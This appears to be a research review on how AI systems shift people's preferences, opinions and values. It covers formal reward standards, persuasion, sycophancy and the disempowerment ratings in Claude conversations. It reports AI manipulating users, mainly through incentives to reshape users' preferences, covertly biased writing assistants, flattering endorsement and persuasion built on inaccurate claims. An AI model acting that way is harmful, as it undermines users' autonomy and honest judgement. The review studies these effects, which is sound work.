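Here $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $\Theta$ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the system. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, for both the world and the person, so the system's actions can change the person. $R_\theta$ gives the ratings of someone in cognitive state $\theta$. Because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, ratings can change without a change in values.

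The designers of a system must then decide whose ratings it should serve. It could serve the person as she is at each moment, or as she was at the start:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is how many steps ahead the system plans. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards. The table below applies them to Lena over ten years, assuming that she judges her first year in the new job by her old ratings and later years by her new ones, and that her values would have stayed the same without the system.

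| Standard | Whose ratings count | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Lena's in each year | 100 | 110 |
| Final | Lena's at the end, applied to every year | 100 | 120 |
| Initial | Lena's at the start | 100 | 20 |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | 100 | 20 |
| Constrained real-time | Lena's in each year, but the system may not alter how they develop | 100 | Ruled out |
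| Myopic | Lena's now, looking one year ahead | 10 | 2 |
| Privileged | Whichever set the designers consider correct | 100 or 10 | 20 or 120 |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every set she could have, none of which may do worse than without the system | Allowed | Ruled out |

Under most of the standards, Lena stays on her ward, but each of them fails in some other case. With real-time reward, a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to change people. Lena's total over four years would be 40 on the ward and 38 in the new job, and the new job's total is higher only after the fifth year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple class of cases with two sets of ratings. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influences, such as clickbait, raise the reward immediately and reduce users' trust in the system later.

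They think recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on human feedback may come closest to final reward, since people rate an answer after it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

A system that optimizes initial reward can lock people into the values it first measured. If designers measured Lena's values after a year of scores, the system would hold her to those values even if she began to doubt them. Such a system can also push people away from the values it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and he would then wish he weren't one.

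The unambiguous standard is more cautious. A policy $\pi$ meets it only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by one set of ratings and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues then choose a policy that nobody could improve by one set of ratings without making it worse by another. This protects every self Lena might have, but often only doing nothing qualifies. They conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can restrict a system to benefits that no version of the person would dispute, and risk its doing very little, or they can judge which influences are acceptable, and risk being wrong.

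Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show why such judgements are hard to avoid. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him, he will believe them and want more. Diana is slumped on her couch scrolling through her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but once it has nudged her into exercising, she wants it to do the same whenever she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system not to show Bob the theories. But both cases have the same ratings, so no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish them.

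This supports the philosophers who look at how a change happens. Diana learns what exercise does for her, while Bob comes to believe things that are probably false. The model can't directly represent a wish about being changed, such as Alice's wish that nobody talk her out of her diet, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding them. They also assume that the system knows everyone's ratings, which makes their problem easier than the real one.

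Later work examines how preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it may ignore, and argues that designers need to know what caused a change. For example, they should normally follow a later answer if the person gave it after thinking harder. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to judging systems only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, because a system could satisfy them by shaping what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis from one user to whole populations. A designer still has to choose among the philosophers' tests to decide whether a change in a user like Lena is legitimate.

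### Evidence for each test

The tests call for different evidence:

- **The earlier self's approval** requires a record from before the influence began, ideally including how the person would feel about being changed. Her memories are a poor substitute, because it is the changed person who remembers.
- **The later self's approval** is the easiest to collect. If users say they regret what they did, that is some evidence against the influence, but contentment shows little unless people who didn't change are less content. To check for adaptation, researchers could restore the missing option and see whether the old preference returns.
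- **Christman's test** requires telling people how an AI system shaped their view, and then seeing whether they keep it. They should have time to think without the system's help.
- **The counterfactual test** requires an experiment that gives the AI to some people at random and withholds it from others. This can reveal an average effect on a thousand nurses, but not what Lena herself would have valued.
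- **Aspiration** requires a history of the change, including whether the person sought it, what she tried along the way and whether she could have turned back.

Researchers would also have to word their questions carefully. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which a question about which path people preferred was reworded to bring their answers closer to a particular mathematical model. The new wording shifted the answers significantly, but towards a different model. A survey taken before and after a year with an AI assistant should therefore use the same wording both times, and a control group should answer it too.

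## Whether AI changes people's views without their noticing

Lena's score changed what she wanted from her work over months, but most experiments on AI's influence last only a few minutes. They can show that a biased, flattering or persuasive AI changed people's views on average, but researchers must ask further questions to find out whether people noticed. People's opinions may also change without their values changing, as when a woman turns against the death penalty because she has learned that courts executed innocent people.

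### Two early experiments

Two experiments published in early 2023 used technology that is now outdated, but later researchers built on them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

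In a survey straight after the task, 45 per cent of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved answers by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and the critical one moved them by 0.19. The effects were small, but the task took only about six minutes.

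Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Ten per cent of those who already agreed with it and 30 per cent of those who disagreed said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

Many of the people who denied any influence may have been right, though. The share who approved of social media rose by only ten percentage points, so perhaps nine in ten would have given the same answer without the assistant. Participants' recollections of their earlier views are more suggestive of unnoticed change. Jakesch and colleagues asked for these at the end, because people who stated their opinions in advance might have felt bound to stick to them. The recollections varied with the assistant by 0.14 standard deviations, which suggests that some participants misremembered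 their original views and so were unlikely to notice a change.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found a better way to test awareness. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they showed each participant one of its answers and then one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone can switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable if they had read advice in favour of it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view.

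Participants then said whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80 per cent thought they would. But Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups should have held much the same views. The judgements participants said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had seen, so some participants must have been wrong about themselves. Only 67 per cent thought that other participants would have made the same judgement without the advice.

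This experiment is good evidence that people can be unaware of an influence, though its sample is a concern. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who remembered the advice may have been more swayed by it. Everyone received advice, so the experiment shows how much the judgements of people given opposite advice differed, but not how far either answer moved people from the view they would have held without it.

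Each participant judged just one dilemma, whether one may kill one person to save five, minutes after reading the advice. We therefore can't tell whether the advice changed their moral principles or only their verdict on an unusual case.

In two studies with 1,925 people in total, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's decisions about as much as an expert's. Neither influenced every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. Advice to take a small immediate reward had no effect. People with a strong fear of being wrong were easier to influence, whether the advice came from an expert or from AI.

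If a chatbot usually gives the same answer to a moral question, its effects on a large population can add up, whereas the effects of random advice would tend to cancel out. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, a change that didn't require its users' agreement.

### Biased suggestions and warnings

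Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the experiment on writing assistants to more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. In March 2026 they published two experiments with more than 2,500 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, some participants wrote a short essay alone and others received suggestions from a biased AI. Those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't.

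Even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views, so reading the suggestions was apparently enough. This counts against one explanation of the earlier result, that people let the assistant write for convenience and then adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the team also tried to protect participants by explaining the AI's bias to some before the exercise and to others afterwards. Neither explanation reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings do help against misinformation.

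One possible reason is that people believed the AI was biased but didn't believe it had affected them. Krügel's participants thought other people were easier to sway than they were, and someone who thinks this has no reason to reconsider her own opinion after a warning. If so, keeping their new opinions after the explanation doesn't show that people pass Christman's test, which is whether they would have accepted those opinions had they known their source.

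Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), in which people classified images made up of dark and light cells, some of them with help from a system that gave wrong answers on one kind of image. Later in the experiment, people who had used the system without a warning misclassified 24 per cent of images of that kind, compared with 15 per cent for people who had been warned and 6 per cent for people who had never had the system's help. But a person who is warned about an image can check her answer by looking again, and she can't check her opinion of the death penalty that way.

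*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. These people could see that it was arguing with them, which is less obvious when an assistant only finishes a sentence. Suspicion may also have kept some of them from correcting their mistakes, since ChatGPT was defending the consensus among academic economists.

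### Flattering advice about quarrels

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models thousands of personal questions and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time.

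Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a critical version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply, and the gaps were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points for being in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points for willingness to make amends.

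These numbers are hard to interpret because the experiment compared flattery with condemnation. Under the instructions in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, the critical AI in the live conversations had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may come from people who felt worse about themselves after the AI criticized them, and we can't tell how either group would have compared with people who had talked to a neutral adviser or to nobody.

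The evidence about noticing is mixed. According to the preprint, participants described the sycophantic AI in terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. But Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that flattery affects users even when they recognise it, and that they don't realise it makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. This is plausible, but the questionnaires were mainly about the quarrel and the AI. To test Jurafsky's claim directly, researchers would have to ask people whether the conversation had changed their minds and compare their answers with what they thought before it.

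The participants in these experiments may all have kept their values. A man who thinks people should apologise when they are in the wrong can keep that belief but conclude from biased advice that he wasn't in the wrong this time. He then unknowingly violates his own ideal by not apologising. His case is like that of Karlan's hiring manager, who relied on a biased filter instead.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer experiment with the comparison groups that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI were asked to discuss personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and about 84 per cent completed them all. The researchers found that the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful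 and less satisfying over time.

This is closer to a change in values than a judgement about one quarrel is, because it could affect how someone treats everyone she knows. But it still isn't the same thing, since a woman can find her sister tiring to talk to and care about her as much as ever. Three weeks is also too short to find out whether she will start to call her sister less often, or stop minding that she does.

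### AI against expert persuaders

People have always changed each other's minds, so it matters whether AI does this more effectively. The same words seem to have much the same effect whether people think an AI or a person wrote them. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that ChatGPT's answer came from a human moral adviser, and it had almost the same effect. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from another person, and this made no significant difference to how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends.

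But an AI can write things a person wouldn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

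The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champion debaters, and most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
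| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a sparring partner | 9.7 |

The AI models did better than every group, by about 4 to 8 points. In the first two experiments, they moved people by an average of 13.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

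The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

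These experiments measured how much people's views changed, but not whether they noticed. Many probably did, because the persuaders, unlike the writing assistants, openly argued for a position. People were much worse at recognising bad reasons for changing their minds. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05).

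Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered plans for the experiments in advance but not for this survey, so its results deserve a little more caution.

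Since a value is a lasting concern, changes that mostly disappear within a year can't have been changes of value. This is the best evidence so far that a single conversation with an AI, however persuasive, mostly changes opinions temporarily. The remaining 1.9 points could matter if people have similar conversations every week and the effects add up, but would matter much less if later conversations pushed people in other directions. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

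Their fourth experiment measured what people did. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, participants were given another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. If the conversation had made people more generous, or more concerned about children in poor countries, they should have given more the second time too.

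### Writing that becomes more alike

*Technohybridism* (2026) summarises several experiments on whether AI makes its users more alike. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with a language model trained to follow instructions produced less varied content as a group. In a study by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories were more similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

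Writers can't easily notice this kind of change because each sees only her own text. If the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study had compared their stories with their usual work, they might have seen only an improvement. Teachers and editors can miss the change too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that essays can get better and more alike at the same time, and that anyone who grades only for quality won't detect the growing similarity.

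People who write more alike may not think more alike. A woman in Chennai might let an assistant turn her account of a harvest festival into something an American magazine would print, and still feel the same about the festival. Jakesch and colleagues measured both writing and opinion, and their results suggest that writing is easier to shift than opinion. Each assistant shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation, but shifted their answers in the later survey by only about a fifth of one. Participants also did much of the writing themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63 per cent of their sentences.

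Taylor would expect this gap to close over time, because he thinks people partly work out what they feel by finding words for it. If the woman in Chennai describes the festival in someone else's terms for ten years, she may come to see it that way. The worry is reasonable, but *Technohybridism* notes that such studies usually cover single sessions or limited samples, so they provide little evidence about change over years.

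Some kinds of AI influence would make people less alike. If two brothers who have quarrelled each ask a sycophantic chatbot who was in the wrong, both may come away more certain that it was the other. An assistant that always nudged its users towards the same answer would make them more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general-purpose assistant may draw many writers towards the same ideas, whereas several assistants with different roles may show them a wider range but risk distracting them.

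### From opinions to lasting values

These results don't show how easily AI could change people's views on things they have cared about for years. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because people's views on it weren't too entrenched. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous quarrels with fairly low stakes, so that people's views of them could change. A mother's commitment to her children might be much harder to change. The researchers also deliberately made some of their assistants strongly biased to find out what such tools could do, so the results don't measure how much ordinary assistants influence people.

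The experiments could also underestimate the effects of AI. Participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar system, often only once. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for three years may trust it more, and it may be better at choosing arguments that persuade her. Records of real use, like the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, cover people who have chosen to rely on an AI but lack a control group.

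To distinguish a changed value from a changed opinion, researchers would also have to ask about things the AI never mentioned. Suppose an assistant persuades a man that the death penalty is wrong because it is cruel. If he now cares more about cruelty in general, he should also be more troubled by overcrowded prisons and factory farms. His views on those should stay the same if he has changed his mind only about the death penalty. The experiments described here asked mostly about the subject of the conversation. Jakesch and colleagues also asked about friendship, mental health and regulation, but always in connection with social media.

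It would be easier to test whether people notice a change in their views over a longer period. Hackenburg and colleagues still had people's original ratings when they contacted them months later. In a future survey, researchers could ask people to recall how they rated a proposal before the conversation and compare their answers with the original ratings. People whose ratings had changed but who remembered always thinking as they do now would have changed their views without noticing.

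## Whether people hand over their judgement and lose the skill

Most people in those experiments hadn't asked an AI what to think. In ordinary life many people do ask, and some ask about their marriages and families. Someone who accepts the answer without working anything out has handed over their judgement, at least on that occasion, and doing this often may make them worse at judging for themselves. There is much better evidence that people hand over their judgement than that they lose the skill.

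### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest body of evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations, in four stages:

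1. Screening: a small model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. It kept 110,233 of them, or about 7 per cent.
2. Rating: a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.
3. Looking for actual distortion: where a rating was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user expressing regret.
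4. Summarising: the model described what Claude and its users had done, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions together.

The ratings measure "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not they did. For value judgements, the rating is "none" if Claude helps a user clarify her own values, "mild" if she occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question, and "moderate" if she regularly asks it to settle such questions, for example whether she is a good person. The rating is "severe" if she systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude and says things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

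Anthropic, in its own summary of the research, gives roughly these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, though Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Moderate cases are at least as important here, because someone who regularly asks a chatbot what is right has already handed over a good deal of their judgement. About one conversation in 190 had moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, and about one in 111 had the same potential to distort actions.

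The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion (Anthropic's summary gives a figure nearer 9.5 per cent), compared with about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 per cent for software development. The overall rates are low partly because some 40 per cent of all the conversations with Claude involved software.

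Sharma and colleagues also measured four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in about one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and severe deference to its authority in one in 3,900. The more severe any of these factors was, the more often the conversation also had the potential for distortion. Some dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. In one group of conversations, users described the AI as their only emotional outlet, and about half of them said this was a problem but carried on. Those users resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since they disapprove of what they keep doing.

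In conversations that could distort value judgements, nearly all users asked the AI for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answer. The AI seems to have forced its judgement on very few of them.

### Regret, and why changed values don't produce it

Signs of actual distortion were much rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, a user appeared to have taken on a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it almost at once. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

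These remarks are the most direct evidence in the study that people can feel estranged from what they do with an AI's help. But many of the messages had gone badly, and some recipients had blocked the sender. A man whose girlfriend left him over a text has a motive for saying that he didn't really write it. The evidence would be stronger if people also disowned messages that had worked.

Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgements in the sample, but their method could have missed some. The model read each conversation separately, so it could detect a harm only if the user mentioned it before the conversation ended. If a woman left her husband on Claude's advice in December and regretted it in March, the sample wouldn't include her regret. Sharma and colleagues add that people can "lose themselves" in a relationship for years before they realise it, and that something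 similar could happen with an AI.

Changes in values are also harder to detect than false beliefs or actions that go against a person's values. Researchers can check a belief against the facts, whatever the believer thinks. A person who has acted against her values still holds them, so she can object to what she did. But if her values have changed, she may well be content, like the reader whose feed taught her to admire angry people. Researchers who look for regret can therefore find a change of values only if it was incomplete or has since worn off.

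The tool for detecting such cases was also largely untested, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't find any real examples to check it against when they developed it. But they report how users rated conversations with actual distortion of value judgements in a separate sample, so the tool must have flagged some there.

Lena's decision would be hard to find in data like these. In variant A, it would appear only if she returned to the same conversation to complain. In variant C, the transcripts might contain only requests for a score.

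### Users' approval and the trend over time

The separate sample consisted of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average when users' actions or value judgements seemed to have actually been distorted, but above average when their beliefs seemed to have been, presumably because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false.

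Users may like being told what to do, or they may like getting help with a hard problem. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so we can't tell which. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a chatbot that asked them what they thought.

This matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to score replies by how good people would find them, on 360 made-up conversations that invited an AI to take over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so in this test training on preferences neither encouraged the AI to take over nor taught it to hold back.

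Over the year, a growing share of the rated conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole rise, because the rates also went up within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may rate a conversation to complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

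### What the ratings measure

Sharma and colleagues define a disempowering value judgement as an inauthentic one, but their ratings mostly measure how much a user delegates. Suppose a woman asks Claude twenty times during a family dispute whether she is being fair, and its answers match what she would have concluded on reflection. The conversation would probably get a high disempowerment rating, though nothing has distorted her values. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deference isn't always harmful.

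The ratings can also miss real distortion, because the instructions excluded cases in which the AI mainly agreed with a value judgement the user had already expressed. Someone flattered into thinking well of his own conduct, as in the sycophancy experiments, might therefore have received a low rating for value judgements. This makes the ratings a poor guide to how often AI distorts people's values, though a better one to how often people hand over their judgement. Handing it over would concern Jaeggi and Hills even if every answer were correct.

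The ratings are only roughly accurate. To check them, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures, giving 350 labels. The model matched these labels exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels and a model that rated everything mild would be within one level of the truth except in severe cases. The difference between mild and moderate also matters a lot, since mild potential for distorting value judgements was three times as common as moderate.

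Small errors matter too when cases are rare. The model rated only about 250 of the screened conversations severe for actions. If it wrongly gave that rating to one screened conversation in a thousand, about 110 of the 250 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations couldn't reveal such a rare error. The screening stage also missed cases. In a test, it discarded about 12 per cent of conversations that would have received a full rating of moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

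A deeper problem is that Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person has to discover for herself. On their scale, the ideal AI helps the user clarify her values and leaves the verdict to her, much like Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. But if a woman says that her husband controls her money and reads her messages, a good friend may tell her that he is abusing her and that she should leave. Claude would tend to get a worse rating for saying the same thing. Yet if she has come to think that she deserves no better, hearing this may bring her closer to what she would value on reflection. And if people partly create their values, as DeGrazia and Leuenberger think, she may not yet have a settled value for Claude's verdict to distort.

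### How far people follow advice

Transcripts seldom show whether users followed the advice they asked for. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, 59.5 per cent said they had followed its advice about hobbies.

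People with serious problems followed the advice less often than others, but 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems still said they had followed it. It made no clear difference whether the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to what is at stake. However, a language model rated the stakes, and only seven participants received advice in the highest of its five bands, so the study offers little evidence about decisions as large as Lena's.

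People can follow advice and still use their own judgement, if they think about a suggestion and agree with it. We can't tell from the trial which participants did this and which simply complied. The trial also relied on what participants said they had done, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Nobody in the trial received advice from a person, so we don't know whether participants would have followed a friend's advice just as often.

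When GPT-4o had personal information about participants, such as their age and questionnaire answers, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The effect is small, but Luettgau and colleagues think it could be larger for an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations.

People who got the chatbot's advice on a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked to it about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. If living by one's values tends to make people feel better, this is slight evidence against the view that AI can bring people closer to their own values. But 20 minutes with a chatbot is a weak test of that view, and the trial didn't measure whether people's decisions fitted their values.

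Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to an AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. This is reassuring about advice with obviously bad reasons, but a fluent chatbot may rarely give such advice.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which AI advisers people would choose. They had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who cared more about friendship than achievement, they would say roughly this:

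- Same decision, same reasons: go to the party, because being there shows your friend that you care.
- Same decision, different reasons: go to the party, because turning up is good for your reputation.
- Different decision, same reasons: stay at home, because you will be a better friend if you don't overstretch yourself.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option. It received 40 per cent of choices, compared with 31 per cent for the one that agreed on both reasons and decision and 29 per cent for the one that agreed only on the decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them alternatives, and people who use it this way are still thinking for themselves. But Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, and didn't ask what the person would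 do. Some participants may have chosen the dissenting adviser because they agreed with its decision.

The preference for the dissenting adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Participants were also warier when the AI had more control. They rejected all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing whom to consult, 27 per cent when choosing an AI to draft a message and 38 per cent when choosing one to act for them. Those who ranked their values most decisively refused a draft 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who ranked them least decisively. All these choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful in a survey than when answering an angry text late at night.

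### Vallor on moral deskilling

If people do hand over much of their judgement, they may lose the skill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made this argument in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015). She compares moral skills with those of machinists, who had fewer chances to practise their trade after factories brought in machines that cut metal automatically. Fewer people mastered the trade, and Vallor thinks technology could affect moral skills in the same way.

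She draws on Aristotle, who thought people became just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. Kindness takes skill as well as good intentions. A kind person has to notice that a colleague is upset, judge whether he would rather talk or be left alone, and find a way to help that doesn't embarrass him. People get better at this by trying, making mistakes and seeing how others react. With enough practice they may develop what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in situations they haven't met before. If technology takes over the activities in which people practise, they may lose these skills or never acquire them.

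One of Vallor's examples is caring for the sick and old. A robot that lifts and washes an old man spares his daughter hard work, but she may also lose chances to learn patience and how to read his moods. Vallor doesn't conclude that such robots are bad. If the robot does the lifting, the daughter may have more energy to listen to her father and become better at caring for him.

According to Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill is disempowering if people need it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. People can lose other skills and be no worse off, such as someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, an example Sharma and colleagues give. A driver can tell whether her GPS works by whether she arrives, but someone who can no longer tell whether advice is fair has no such check on her adviser.

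How likely people are to lose the skill of judgement depends on how much practice AI takes away. A nurse makes dozens of small moral judgements during a shift, most of them too quickly to consult anyone. She is more likely to ask an AI about a large decision, such as whether to move her father into a care home. She may face only a few decisions like that in her life, so she can't easily make up for the lost practice.

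### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means giving a tool a particular task, as when a shopkeeper adds up a bill on a calculator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the output supports a person's judgement or replaces it.

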